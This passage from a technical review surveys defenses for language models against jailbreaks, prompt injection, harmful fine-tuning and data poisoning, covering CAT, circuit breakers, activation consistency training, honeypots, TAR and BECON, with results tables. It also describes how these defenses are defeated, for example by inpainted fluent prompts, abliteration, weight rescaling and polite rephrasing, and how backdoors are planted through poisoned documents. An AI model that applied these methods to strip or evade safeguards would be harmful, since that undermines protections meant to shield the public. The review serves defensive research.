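All three methods use much less compute than R2D2. Xhonneux and colleagues count 2,570 passes through the model for one attack in R2D2 and 20 in CAT. For a full training run, they count 165.6 million and 234,000, a ratio of about 700. However, they assumed that R2D2 improves 32 attack prompts in each training step, while Mazeika and colleagues describe eight, so the true ratio may be closer to 180.

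In some comparisons, computing time falls by less than the number of passes. Sheshadri and colleagues' method needed less than 1/700 of R2D2's passes but about 1/36 of its GPU-hours, probably because a processor can test many token swaps at once. Xhonneux and colleagues found that a single update of Mistral's weights on one A100 processor took 26 minutes with R2D2 and 3.2 seconds with CAT. CAT's ten steps may be more than a developer needs, since one large step gave a small Gemma model similar protection against GCG, with slightly worse results on ordinary tasks.

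### A theory of why it works, and ER-CAT

Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, give the first mathematical analysis of why training on vectors that match no text should protect a model against text attacks. They study a much simpler model than an LLM, a transformer with linear attention that solves regression problems from examples in its prompt. The prompt contains N solved examples and one unsolved query, and an embedding matrix W converts each example into a vector.

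In training, an adversary may move each example's embedding by up to ε. In testing, a different adversary alters the last M examples themselves by up to ρ each, much as a jailbreak adds a suffix to a prompt. Fu and Wang prove that the expected error under this attack satisfies:

error ≤ O( (1 + Mρ²/N²) × Σσᵢ⁴ / (σ_min⁴ + ε⁴) ) + O(1)

The O( ) notation leaves out constant factors. The σᵢ are the singular values of W, which measure how much W stretches space in different directions, and σ_min is the smallest.

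The bound suggests that raising ε in training should make the model more robust to altered inputs, because ε is in the denominator. It also suggests that the embedding matrix should have singular values that are neither very large nor very small. Neither result is certain, since lowering an upper bound on the error doesn't prove that the error falls, and the O(1) term remains however large ε becomes. The proof also uses a simplified training loss and a model that fits straight lines, a task that doesn't involve harmful requests.

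Fu and Wang turned the second prediction into a method called ER-CAT, which adds a penalty for uneven singular values to the CAT loss:

ER-CAT loss = CAT loss + β × Σ(σᵢ − mean of σ)²

They tested it on six models and six attacks, with 100 harmful requests and five tries per jailbreak prompt. GCG, BEAST, GCQ and a second attack called AutoDAN each append a 20-token suffix but choose the tokens differently. The other two attacks are PAIR and DeepInception, which wraps the request in a fixed role-play story. Each cell of the table gives the ASR in percent for the original model, then CAT, then ER-CAT.

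| Model | GCG | BEAST | GCQ | AutoDAN | DeepInception | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 84.6 / 12.6 / 16.4 | 81.8 / 14.4 / 16.2 | 75.0 / 4.6 / 6.4 | 14.8 / 0.4 / 2.2 | 39.8 / 5.8 / 8.2 | 64.4 / 7.8 / 16.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 74.6 / 7.4 / 7.6 | 65.8 / 5.0 / 6.6 | 69.8 / 3.2 / 3.2 | 43.0 / 0.8 / 0.4 | 49.8 / 1.0 / 0.8 | 56.0 / 12.2 / 16.2 |
| Llama 2 7B | 41.0 / 23.6 / 15.6 | 18.2 / 17.2 / 10.4 | 5.6 / 8.0 / 1.2 | 7.2 / 4.0 / 0.4 | 30.8 / 8.0 / 2.0 | 24.2 / 13.4 / 4.6 |
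| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.2 / 3.4 / 2.4 | 20.8 / 4.4 / 9.0 | 6.0 / 0 / 0 | 5.4 / 0 / 0 | 37.6 / 0 / 0 | 41.8 / 5.0 / 3.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 71.2 / 20.6 / 16.8 | 71.6 / 21.2 / 15.4 | 59.8 / 17.8 / 6.6 | 15.6 / 0 / 0 | 58.5 / 0.2 / 1.4 | 46.2 / 15.2 / 13.6 |
| Gemma 2B | 41.8 / 18.0 / 16.0 | 37.2 / 11.2 / 10.4 | 10.6 / 2.6 / 6.2 | 4.0 / 0.2 / 1.6 | 15.4 / 0.2 / 0 | 21.0 / 4.4 / 3.6 |

These figures are averages over the five tries. If one success in the five tries counts as a break, the ASR of GCG against Qwen with ER-CAT is 30% instead of 16.8%.

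The next table shows the average across the six attacks and the AlpacaEval win rate, which is the length-adjusted share of answers that a judge model prefers to those of an older OpenAI model.

| Model | Average ASR, CAT | Average ASR, ER-CAT | Win rate, original | Win rate, CAT | Win rate, ER-CAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 7.6% | 10.9% | 76.9% | 36.7% | 65.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 4.9% | 5.8% | 91.0% | 15.8% | 29.1% |
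| Llama 2 7B | 12.4% | 5.7% | 86.7% | 67.5% | 65.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.1% | 2.5% | 86.0% | 45.7% | 29.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.5% | 9.0% | 91.1% | 77.1% | 74.1% |
| Gemma 2B | 6.1% | 6.3% | 64.0% | 41.8% | 40.4% |

CAT had low attack success rates, but its win rates fell by 14 to 75 points, even though Fu and Wang had loosened the limits on the loss to preserve helpfulness.

They conclude that ER-CAT offers a better trade-off, but this is true of at most four models. Vicuna and Mistral became much more helpful and slightly less robust, while Llama 2 and Qwen became more robust and slightly less helpful. Llama 3.1 lost another 16 points of win rate and was no more robust on average.

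Fu and Wang also gave the harmful requests a lower weight in ER-CAT (0.1) than in CAT (0.5), which could by itself explain the better win rates of Vicuna and Mistral. Varying β between 0.2 and 1.0 had no consistent effect, which is odd if the penalty causes the improvement. Fu and Wang suspect that their optimizer, which rescales gradients, cancels much of the change. ER-CAT added 1.5 to 3.5 minutes to training, which took about 15 minutes with CAT for most of the models.

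### Vectors that nobody can type

In the two-dimensional example, the perturbed embedding was (3.3, 3.6), which is probably not the embedding of any token. Suppose the nearest other token is at (5, 2). It is 2.8 away from the original embedding, almost six times the limit ε. The training therefore covers many vectors that no prompt can produce and misses the effect of changing even a single word, while a translation or paraphrase changes nearly every word.

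Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, measured how many attacks this lets through. In an attack they call inpainting, they used a diffusion language model, which can fill in any missing part of a text, to write prompts that would naturally precede a given harmful answer. Best-of-N, another attack in the table, makes random changes to a prompt until one version works. The MixAT defense trains on both attack prompts and embedding perturbations, and DAT is Hu and colleagues' own method.

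| Llama 3 8B | ASR, GCG | ASR, Best-of-N | ASR, inpainting | ASR, any of five attacks | XSTest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 39% | 99% | 98% | 100% | 66.0% |
| CAT | 4% | 0% | 88% | 88% | 46.4% |
| LAT | 9% | 0% | 94% | 94% | 44.4% |
| MixAT | 4% | 2% | 77% | 77% | 45.6% |
| Inpainting prompts only | 20% | 88% | 23% | 88% | 53.6% |
| DAT | 8% | 0% | 32% | 36% | 46.4% |

The earlier defenses stop GCG but fail against fluent text, which is the more practical choice for an attacker without access to the model's weights. Chen and colleagues point out that, in prompt injection, gradient-based attacks like GCG produce unreadable strings that a filter for improbable text can easily catch.

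Refusal-feature training has a similar weakness. Yu and colleagues found that GCG could still jailbreak their Llama model with suffixes that made it answer in Italian or slangy English. They had calculated the refusal feature from standard English instructions, so it may represent harm less well in other kinds of language.

The mismatch can also cause needless refusals. If a model learns to refuse everything within a certain distance of a harmful prompt, it may also refuse harmless prompts, and more of them as ε grows. On Vicuna, Fu and Wang saw CAT's win rate drop quickly as ε increased. Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues (2024) offer a related explanation in *Exploiting the Layered Intrinsic Dimensionality of Deep Models for Practical Adversarial Training*. They found that training on perturbations outside the small part of the vector space that real data occupies mostly improves robustness,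 while training on perturbations inside it mostly improves ordinary performance. In models like Llama, perturbing the first layer produces the highest share of examples outside that part of the space.

The wording of the training data causes some of the refusals too. When Xhonneux and colleagues asked 5,700 MMLU questions in chat format, the CAT version of Zephyr 7B refused 217 and the original model refused none. But R2D2, which trains on text, refused 308. The R2D2 model also refused "Tell me a story" but complied with "Could you please tell me a story?", presumably because the harmful requests in its training data were phrased as commands. Polite phrasing also got it to explain how to build a bomb.

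Researchers disagree on how common these refusals are. XSTest consists largely of harmless requests that look dangerous. Yu and colleagues report that the LAT version of Llama 3 8B complied with 98% of the harmless ones, while Hu and colleagues give it a score of 44.4%. Their figures for the original model also differ (97% and 66%), so the scores are comparable only within each study.

### Attempts to close the gap

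DAT applies CAT to more realistic prompts. For each of 100 kinds of harmful request, Hu and colleagues generated 1,000 prompts by inpainting and kept the 16 that worked best on the model they were defending. They then perturbed the embeddings of those prompts during training. With DAT, at least one of five attacks succeeded on 36% of requests, compared with 88% for CAT. For Qwen2.5 14B, the figures were 18% with DAT and 93% with CAT.

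Both the inpainting prompts and the perturbations contributed to DAT's robustness. A model trained on the prompts without perturbations resisted inpainting but not Best-of-N. The choice of prompts also mattered. In models tuned to comply equally often with harmless requests, training on the best 16 prompts per request stopped 78% of inpainting attacks, while training on the worst 16 stopped 39%. DAT's result against inpainting somewhat overstates its robustness, because the same kind of program generated the training prompts and the test attacks. DAT also didn't reduce needless refusals compared with CAT, since its XSTest score was the same as CAT's for Llama and lower for Qwen. Generating and testing 100,000 candidate prompts uses some of the computing time that CAT saves, although a developer needs to do it only once per model.

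*Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Birrell and colleagues, 2026) keeps the existing perturbations but changes how much each example counts. Its method, WARDEN, weights examples in proportion to exp(loss / τ), so a smaller τ concentrates training on the examples with the highest loss. With τ = 1, an example with a loss of 2.5 counts about seven times as much as one with a loss of 0.5. For Mistral 7B, WARDEN lowered the average ASR of a CAT variant from 44% to 21%. Llama 3 8B trained with one version of WARDEN had an ASR of zero but answered only 65% of simple harmless requests.

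WARDEN can't add kinds of prompts that the training data lacks, and Zhang and colleagues didn't test it against inpainting. Results depend heavily on the choice of attacks. For MixAT on Llama 3 8B, Zhang and colleagues measured an average attack success rate of 3.1% across four attacks, whereas Hu and colleagues measured 77% with inpainting alone.

Another approach uses only vectors that real tokens can produce. Software normally divides a text into tokens in one standard way, but many other divisions are possible, and the AdvTok attack searches for one that gets past a model's refusals. *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior* (2026) describes training a model to behave consistently across different divisions of the same prompt. In OLMo-2-7B, this cut AdvTok's success rate from 40% to 2%. The training also helped against prompts with random character errors, but it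 helped against adversarial suffixes only when it also matched the model's activations in every layer at the end of the prompt.

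## Robust training of internal representations and weights

A model trained to refuse can still write a competent harmful answer if an attack gets past the refusal. Circuit breaking is meant to degrade that answer.

### Circuit breaking

An attacker can disguise a harmful request in many ways. But Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, reasoned that the model must pass through similar internal states to write the harmful answer, whichever disguise worked. Training the model to disrupt those states requires examples of harmful answers, but developers don't have to predict attacks or search for jailbreaks.

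The training program keeps a frozen copy of the original model and compares its activations with those of the model being trained:

loss = c_s × max(0, cos(h(s), h₀(s))) + c_r × ‖h(r) − h₀(r)‖

Here s is a harmful text, r is an ordinary one, h₀ is the original model's activation and h is the new model's. The cosine similarity of two vectors, cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖), is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The first term therefore stays above zero until the new activation on harmful text is at right angles to the original. The second term grows as soon as an activation on ordinary text moves from its original value.

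Suppose the original activation on a harmful text is (3, 4). The numbers are invented, and real activations have thousands of dimensions.

| New activation | Cosine similarity with (3, 4) | First term, before weighting |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | (9 + 16) ÷ 25 = 1 | 1 |
| (5, 0) | (15 + 0) ÷ 25 = 0.6 | 0.6 |
| (4, −3) | (12 − 12) ÷ 25 = 0 | 0 |
| (−3, −4) | (−9 − 16) ÷ 25 = −1 | 0 |

Turning an activation past a right angle does not lower the loss further. If an activation on ordinary text moves from (1, 2) to (1, 2.5), the second term is 0.5.

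During training, the weight on harmful text, c_s, falls steadily to half its starting value, while the weight on ordinary text, c_r, rises from zero to the same level. Training therefore starts by disrupting the harmful states and gradually puts more weight on preserving the rest.

A model that already refuses well poses a practical problem, because a harmful request mostly produces the activations of a refusal. Zou and colleagues got around this by removing the request from many training examples, leaving only the harmful answer. They also included refusals among the texts to preserve, so the model would keep refusing normally when it could.

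The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) for several attacks not used in training. R2D2 is the Mistral model trained on GCG prompts.

| | Mistral 7B | R2D2 | Mistral 7B, circuit breaking | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 8B, circuit breaking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 88.7% | 7.8% | 11.2% | 44.5% | 2.5% |
| PAIR | 69.5% | 59.9% | 23.3% | 18.7% | 7.5% |
| Prefilling | 95.0% | 46.9% | 4.9% | 84.9% | 3.3% |
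| Altered embeddings | 92.1% | 46.3% | 15.7% | 80.4% | 9.6% |
| Average of ten tests | 76.7% | 31.7% | 9.8% | 38.1% | 3.8% |
| MT-Bench score (out of 10) | 7.60 | 6.00 | 7.53 | 8.05 | 8.00 |

R2D2 did slightly better than circuit breaking against GCG, the attack it was trained on, and much worse against most of the others. Circuit breaking also barely lowered scores on MT-Bench, but it increased false refusals. On requests from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, the refusal rate rose from 2.2% to 6.2% for Llama and from 2.0% to 3.4% for Mistral.

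The protection depends on which harmful examples are used in training. When Zou and colleagues trained on one category of harm and tested on another, the method worked best on categories close to the training data, and training on cybercrime alone generalized less well than training on broader categories. They designed the method for single exchanges and for content that a model should never produce, so it doesn't help when the same text is acceptable from one user and harmful from another.

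An alternative to circuit breaking leaves the model's weights unchanged and adds a small classifier that reads its activations and stops the answer when it detects harm. With about as many false refusals, this lowered Llama's average attack success rate (ASR) on five tests from 32.6% to 6.8%, compared with 3.1% for circuit breaking. Much of the benefit is therefore available without retraining, at least against attackers who don't know about the classifier.

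An attacker who has the weights can use more effective attacks. *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn, 2024) made a few changes to the embedding attack and broke the released models every time. *Deep Ignorance* showed that even harmless fine-tuning undoes circuit breaking.

### Activation consistency training

Activation consistency training (ACT) pulls a model's activations on a manipulated prompt toward those on the plain version of the same prompt, whereas circuit breaking pushes activations away from their original values. Irpan and colleagues introduced ACT in 2025. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (Shah, Brinkmann and Angell, 2026) applied it to reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. These models can recognize a request as harmful early in their reasoning and then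 produce reasoning that justifies complying.

Each training example is a pair of prompts, such as a plain harmful request and a jailbreak that disguises it. The two usually have no wording in common, but both end with the same six or so formatting tokens, which close the user's message and open the model's reply. The activations at those tokens already depend on everything before them. ACT matches them in every layer:

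loss = average over pairs of Σ over layers ℓ and shared tokens t of ‖h(manipulated)[ℓ, t] − h₀(plain)[ℓ, t]‖²

The target h₀ comes from the original model and stays fixed. Training holds constant the internal state from which the model starts to reason, so if the original model would refuse the plain request, the trained model should begin its reply to the jailbreak in the same refusing state. For prompt injection, the plain prompt is the user's task with clean data, so the model should begin as if the injection weren't there. A second term applies the same loss to ordinary prompts to keep the model from drifting.

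This only works if the original model handles the plain prompt correctly. A model that answers a harmful request when asked directly would learn to answer the disguised version too.

The method needs little data. The jailbreak defense used about 100 pairs and 100 ordinary prompts, and the program computes the target activations only once. Shah and colleagues also tested an alternative called bias-augmented consistency training (BCT). It trains the model to reproduce its whole response to the plain prompt, including the chain of thought, which may run to thousands of tokens.

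For each defended model, a new attacker was trained by reinforcement learning. The attacker had 40 tries at each harmful request and could read the defended model's earlier answers. In the table, a request counts as broken if any try succeeded.

| Model | ASR, undefended | ASR, BCT | ASR, ACT | MMLU, undefended | MMLU, BCT | MMLU, ACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 94% | 1% | 1% | 83.1% | 80.7% | 75.2% |
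| Qwen3-8B | 100% | 30% | 0% | 80.3% | 79.3% | 75.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 100% | 36% | 14% | 60.9% | 58.8% | 57.4% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 88% | 57% | 33% | 69.6% | 69.2% | 66.9% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 97% | 15% | 0% | 75.9% | 73.5% | 70.1% |

ACT made every model at least as robust as BCT did, but it lowered MMLU scores by 2.7 to 7.9 points. On GPT-OSS-20B, BCT gave the same protection and lowered the MMLU score by less than a third as much.

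The zeros deserve some caution because each attacker practiced on only 15 requests and made about 1,800 attempts. However, the judge gave partial credit for answers that partly complied, so the attacker could learn something even from failed attempts.

Prompt injection was harder to stop. On Qwen3-8B, ACT cut the success rate of fixed injections in one test from 64.8% to 0.7%, but an attacker trained against the defended model and given eight tries per task still succeeded on 59.3% of tasks. On Gemma, the attacker succeeded on at least 96% of tasks, with or without a defense. These attacks only had to make the model begin its answer with "Hacked!", and the tests didn't include agents using tools.

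Shah and colleagues investigated why ACT resists jailbreaks better than BCT. They replaced the defended models' reasoning with reasoning in which the undefended model had concluded that it should comply. The ACT models still refused at least 98% of the time, while most of the BCT models followed the planted reasoning. BCT apparently teaches safe reasoning followed by a safe answer, so the answer changes if the reasoning does, whereas ACT acts before the reasoning starts.

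In Qwen3-8B, ACT training amounted largely to a shift in one direction in each layer. Adding that shift to the original model made it refuse almost all jailbreaks, and subtracting it from the defended model made it comply with most of them. The effect was clear in both Qwen models and partial in the other three. An attacker with both the original and defended weights could therefore calculate the shift and remove the defense without fine-tuning, so ACT is better suited to models that users can reach only through a company's interface.

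### Answers that look harmful but are useless

Some attacks will succeed against any of these models, and the damage then depends on what the model writes. In *Training with Honeypots*, Simko, Pandey and colleagues (2026) train the model to respond in these cases with a honeypot, which resembles harmful instructions but has no practical use. For example, a model asked how to build malware might begin by telling the user to tap the Ctrl key three times.

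An uncensored model wrote the honeypots. Training penalizes both honeypots and genuinely harmful answers, since a refusal is better than either, and adds a preference between them:

preference loss = −log σ( β × [ s(honeypot) − s(harmful) − m ] )

Here s is the average log-probability per token that the model assigns to an answer, m is a margin, and β sets the strength of the preference. With β = 1 and m = 0, the loss is 2.1 when the honeypot scores −3 and the harmful answer scores −1. If training reverses the two scores, the loss falls to 0.1.

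Four common automated judges each flagged 92% to 96% of the genuinely harmful training answers and 84% to 95% of the honeypots. On a usability scale from 0 to 4, people rated the harmful answers 3.38 and the honeypots 1.50. An ordinary ASR would therefore miss much of the benefit, so Simko and colleagues also used a stronger judge that checks for usable guidance. The table shows results against an attacker trained by reinforcement learning. Its ASR column averages the verdicts of the stronger judge and three of the common ones. The likelihood penalty is a simple defense that makes harmful text less probable.

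| Model and defense | ASR, average of four judges | Share of attacks giving usable guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, likelihood penalty | 78.6% | 58.1% |
| The same with honeypots | 59.9% | 32.2% |
| Llama 3 8B, circuit breaking | 47.4% | 12.7% |
| The same with honeypots | 54.6% | 20.0% |
| Qwen3 8B, likelihood penalty | 74.0% | 59.5% |
| The same with honeypots | 53.0% | 39.0% |
| Qwen3 8B, circuit breaking | 72.8% | 44.4% |
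| The same with honeypots | 55.1% | 8.3% |

Honeypots helped in three of the four cases but made circuit breaking worse on Llama 3. The team had chosen the training settings using attacks on embeddings, and the strong preference that worked best against those attacks was apparently a poor choice against the trained attacker.

Both columns may overstate the method's benefit, the second more than the first, because the team told the stronger judge to treat honeypots as unusable. But honeypot training also lowered the average human rating of successful attacks on Qwen3 with circuit breaking, from 1.95 to 0.84. It lowered scores on standard ability tests by at most about 1.5 points.

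A honeypot only works if the attacker can't easily spot it. A chemist would probably recognize a nonsensical synthesis, but would also have less need for the chatbot. For someone running thousands of automated attacks, checking each answer with a better judge or a human expert adds real work. The method helped less consistently when the attacker could tune embeddings directly on usable harmful answers, which requires access to the model's weights.

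### TAR: rehearsing the fine-tuning attack

To prepare open-weight models for fine-tuning attacks, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, simulated such attacks during training. Their method, Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), has this objective:

min over θ of { λ_TR × average over attacks of L_TR(attack(θ)) + λ_retain × L_retain(θ) }

The function attack(θ) gives the weights after an attacker has fine-tuned the model. The first term is low if the safeguard still works at those weights. The second keeps the model's predictions and activations on ordinary text close to what they were.

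To make a model withhold knowledge of dangerous biology, training proceeds as follows.

1. The developer applies an ordinary safeguard, which maps the model's activations on dangerous text to random vectors.
2. The program copies the model and fine-tunes the copy on dangerous text for 64 steps, as an attacker would.
3. At intervals along the way, it measures how uncertain the copy is about the next token of a dangerous text. The more uncertain, the lower the loss.
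4. It computes the gradient of that loss at the copy's weights, but uses it to update the weights of the original.
5. It discards the copy and starts again, 750 times in all.

The fourth step is a shortcut that applies the gradient from the attacked weights directly to the original weights. Suppose the model had a single weight of 2, the attack moved it to 1.5 and the gradient there was 3. With a learning rate of 0.1, the program would change the original weight to 2 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.7. An exact calculation would also include how moving the starting point changes where the attack ends, which would require tracing the effect through all 64 steps.

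The choice of loss in the third step mattered a great deal. When Tamirisa and colleagues rewarded the model for maximizing the attacker's prediction errors, the errors rose sharply in the first few steps of the attack and then fell quickly. Rewarding uncertainty instead kept the errors high throughout the attack.

The team attacked Llama 3 8B models with up to 26 kinds of fine-tuning, mostly for 500 steps. Random guessing scores 25% on the WMDP tests of proxy knowledge.

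| Subject | WMDP, no defense | WMDP, RMU after attack | WMDP, TAR after attack | MMLU, no defense | MMLU, TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5% | 64.9% | 35.2% | 67.3% | 54.7% |
| Chemistry | 47.8% | 46.0% | 27.1% | 68.2% | 56.5% |
| Computer security | 46.4% | 42.2% | 28.6% | 68.2% | 60.7% |

This was far more resistance than any earlier method had shown, but scores on the parts of MMLU unrelated to the withheld subject fell by 8 to 13 points. Results for refusals were weaker. After fine-tuning attacks, jailbreaks succeeded 63.9% of the time against the TAR model and 72.5% against the ordinary one. Conversation quality, as measured by MT-Bench, fell from 8.1 to 6.3. Training ran on eight A100 processors, and simulating attacks on a much larger model would take a lot of compute.

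TAR's resistance to 1,000-step attacks was also unstable. Tamirisa and colleagues report that Qi and colleagues later found it varied with the order in which the attacker's program shuffled the data. This was partly because the training library had ignored the researchers' random seeds, so the test attacks repeated shuffling orders already used in training. After this bug was fixed, the protection held for 500 steps and became erratic after that.

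The defense also depends on which attacks the developer thinks to simulate, since an attacker needs only one that the training missed. Early versions failed when the attacker fine-tuned on ordinary text first and then on biology, which brought the WMDP score back to 58.7%. Adding a 64-step version of that attack to the training lowered the score to 29.7%.

### Later tests of tamper resistance

Independent testers have found much less protection. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested nine tampering attacks on 21 open-weight models, five of which had extra defenses. For each attack and model, a program searched 40 combinations of settings for the one that made the model most harmful without lowering its score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, by more than a tenth. On a scale where 0 is a refusal and 1 is full, convincing help with a harmful request, the worst attack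 on each model scored at least 0.74.

The released TAR model did better than the others in the worst case, beating an ordinary Llama 3 8B by 0.12. But it scored about 18% on MMLU-Pro before any attack, compared with 45% for the ordinary model. Failure to follow the requested answer format explains eight points of the gap, and wrong answers explain the rest. When Hossain and colleagues applied TAR themselves to three models, it lowered the average harm score of one from 0.85 to 0.79 but did not lower the scores of the other two. Six other defenses did no better overall. However, *TamperBench* measures refusals, and TAR's best results were for withholding knowledge.

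Some of these defenses do work against a weak attacker. When the attacker was limited to at most 64 training steps and 2% harmful data, a tuned version of a method called Booster cut the harm score of Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07. These limits fit a customer who fine-tunes on carelessly collected data better than they fit someone trying to break the model.

An attacker may not need fine-tuning. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, removed the refusal direction from the weights of defended models, a technique called abliteration that takes a few hundred prompts and some arithmetic. On one set of harmful requests to Llama 3.1 8B, abliteration raised the ASR from 5% to 26% against TAR and from 2% to 73% against SEAM. SEAM, a 2025 defense, arranges the gradients so that training on harmful data damages the model's general ability.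 This doesn't prevent abliteration, which involves no training.

Those figures count an attack as successful if any of 96 edited versions of the model complies. A single version, chosen using separate requests, still achieved an ASR of 58% against SEAM but only 6% against TAR. Kuo and colleagues reasonably conclude that a safeguard that protects refusals from removal by fine-tuning leaves the harmful knowledge in place for other attacks to reach.

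### Making harmful fine-tuning slow

*Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) describes BECON, a newer method that works on the shape of the loss instead of simulating whole attacks. Fine-tuning moves the weights downhill, so each step achieves little if the harmful loss is nearly flat around the released weights. Progress is also slow if the loss curves steeply in some directions and gently in others, because the steep directions force the attacker to take small steps. The ratio of the steepest curvature to the gentlest is called the condition number.

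BECON's training loss combines these ideas:

loss = L_align + λ₁ × L_plateau + λ₂ × L_min − λ₃ × L_max

L_align trains the model to refuse harmful requests. L_plateau measures how much the harmful loss would fall after one small training step by an attacker, so reducing it makes the harmful loss flatter around the current weights. The last two terms lower an estimate of the smallest curvature and raise an estimate of the largest. Exact curvature is impossible to calculate for a model with billions of weights, so the method estimates it from the gradients of a few small batches. In a test with partly harmful fine-tuning data, L_plateau alone lowered the share of harmful responses from 23.9% to 10.4%, the curvature terms alone lowered it to 20.1%, and all three together lowered it to 3.7%.

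With enough training, an attacker who uses only harmful examples can overcome this defense. The table shows the share of harmful responses from Llama 2 7B after different numbers of passes through the data. RepNoise, an earlier defense, pushes representations of harmful text toward noise.

| Passes through the data | TAR | RepNoise | BECON |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42.6% | 13.0% | 1.0% |
| 10 | 50.6% | 16.3% | 3.4% |
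| 20 | 54.5% | 15.7% | 27.5% |
| 50 | 55.1% | 43.4% | 50.2% |
| 100 | 54.9% | 55.8% | 52.5% |

Raising the learning rate from 0.00001 to 0.00005 similarly increased BECON's share from 1% to 34%. Nguyen and colleagues say their method slows harmful fine-tuning but doesn't prevent it. The method lowered two of four scores for general ability by about four points, barely changed a third and raised the fourth. The defended model also learned grade-school mathematics slightly less well from harmless data.

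Protection that depends on the shape of the loss has another weakness, because an attacker can change that shape without changing the model's behavior. Suppose a model multiplies two weights, a and b, and uses only the product. The pairs (1, 1) and (8, ⅛) give the same output, but one gradient step of size 0.01 toward a larger product raises it by about 0.01 × (a² + b²). That is 0.02 for the first pair and 0.64 for the second, so the rescaled model learns about 32 times as fast.

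Transformers contain many such pairs. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, used them to challenge the finding that filtered models resist fine-tuning. In two models from *Deep Ignorance*, they multiplied one set of attention weights by 8 and divided its partner by 8, which takes a single pass over those weights. After 293 steps of fine-tuning on biology questions without rescaling, the filtered model answered 58.5% of the training questions correctly and the unfiltered model answered 68.9%. With rescaling, the filtered model reached 69.3%. Rescaling the unfiltered model in the other direction made it learn more slowly than the filtered one.

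The experiment shows that the number of steps an attack takes is a poor measure of what a model has forgotten. It does not go as far as Rosati and colleagues' conclusion that the advantage of filtering may be little more than an accident of how the weights are scaled. On questions held out of training, the rescaled filtered model scored 54% and the ordinary unfiltered one 60%, and an attacker could also look for a scaling that speeds up the attack on the unfiltered model. The runs were also far shorter than the 10,000-step attacks in *Deep Ignorance*.

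Their mathematical result is firmer. They construct a model whose internal representation contains no information about the forbidden answers, yet which recovers them in one gradient step. So measuring how much information was removed from a model cannot, by itself, guarantee that recovery will be slow.

### Guarantees against poisoned data

Guarantees are easier to obtain for data poisoning, where the attacker can add examples but can't change the weights directly. The voting method in NIST's taxonomy provides one. The developer splits the training data into k separate parts, trains one model on each and takes the most common answer. A document's content alone determines which part it goes into, so adding a poisoned document doesn't move the others and can corrupt only one model.

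If the winning answer has n₁ votes and the runner-up has n₂, a corrupted model can at worst take one vote from the winner and give it to the runner-up. The winner is therefore safe from r poisoned documents whenever

2r < n₁ − n₂

If eleven models vote 9 to 2, an attacker who planted any three of the documents could only have narrowed the vote to 6 to 5, so the answer would be the same, though four planted documents might change it. The developer can calculate this guarantee for each input as it arrives, without finding the poison or knowing the trigger.

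The same arithmetic shows why nobody builds a large chatbot this way. To withstand the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues used to plant a backdoor, the winner must lead by more than 500 votes, so the developer needs at least 501 models that all agree. Their largest model had 13 billion parameters and was trained on about 260 billion tokens. Splitting that text 501 ways leaves 519 million tokens per model, enough for 26 million parameters at their ratio of 20 tokens per parameter. The developer could train larger models on these small shares, but each would contain little knowledge, and all 501 would have to run to generate each token.

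Agreement is also unlikely on free text. A good answer can begin in many ways, so the votes will split even without poisoning. To guarantee a whole answer, the lead must be large enough at every token.

Another approach limits how far any one example can move the weights. The training program shortens any example's gradient that exceeds a maximum length, then adds random noise to the sum of the gradients. With enough noise, this satisfies a condition called differential privacy. In its simplest form, adding or removing one example changes the probability of any training outcome by a factor of at most e^ε, where a smaller ε requires more noise. For r examples, the factor is at most e^(rε).

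That bound also weakens quickly as the number of poisoned documents grows. With ε = 0.1, a strict setting, one poisoned document can raise the probability of a backdoor by about 11%. For 250 documents the factor is e²⁵, or about 72 billion, which is too large to rule anything out. Keeping the factor to 2 would require an ε of about 0.003, and the added noise would probably prevent the model from learning most of what it was supposed to learn. Limiting gradients may still weaken poison in practice, but it provides no useful guarantee.

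Trimming leaves out the examples that the model fits worst. In a web-scale corpus, these include text in rare languages, unusual code and difficult mathematics. Trimming may also keep a fluent poisoned document because the model fits it very well.

These methods suit smaller systems better. Voting is easy for a moderation classifier with two possible outputs, and a developer can fine-tune many small LoRA adapters on separate parts of a dataset. Withstanding the 100 poisoned examples in Wan and colleagues' attack would still take 201 adapters. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) calls research on mathematically verifiable safety limits promising but notes that nobody has demonstrated such limits at the scale of leading models.

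Some training methods make a model less sensitive to poisoned fine-tuning data, though they offer no guarantee. Nguyen and colleagues fine-tuned defended models on 1,000 examples, mostly mathematics problems, and varied the share that was harmful. When 25% of the examples were harmful, an ordinary safety-trained model gave harmful responses 27.9% of the time, compared with 7.1% for the BECON model. The provider controlled the training settings in this test, so the customer couldn't train for longer.

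### What the attacker is allowed to do

The defenses differ most in what their designers assume an attacker can change.

| Family | Attacker the designers had in mind | Attacker who falls outside that |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit breaking | Writes any prompt, seeking content that is always harmful | Fine-tunes the weights or optimizes embeddings freely |
| Activation consistency training | Disguises a request that the model would refuse if asked plainly | Has the weights and subtracts the learned shift |
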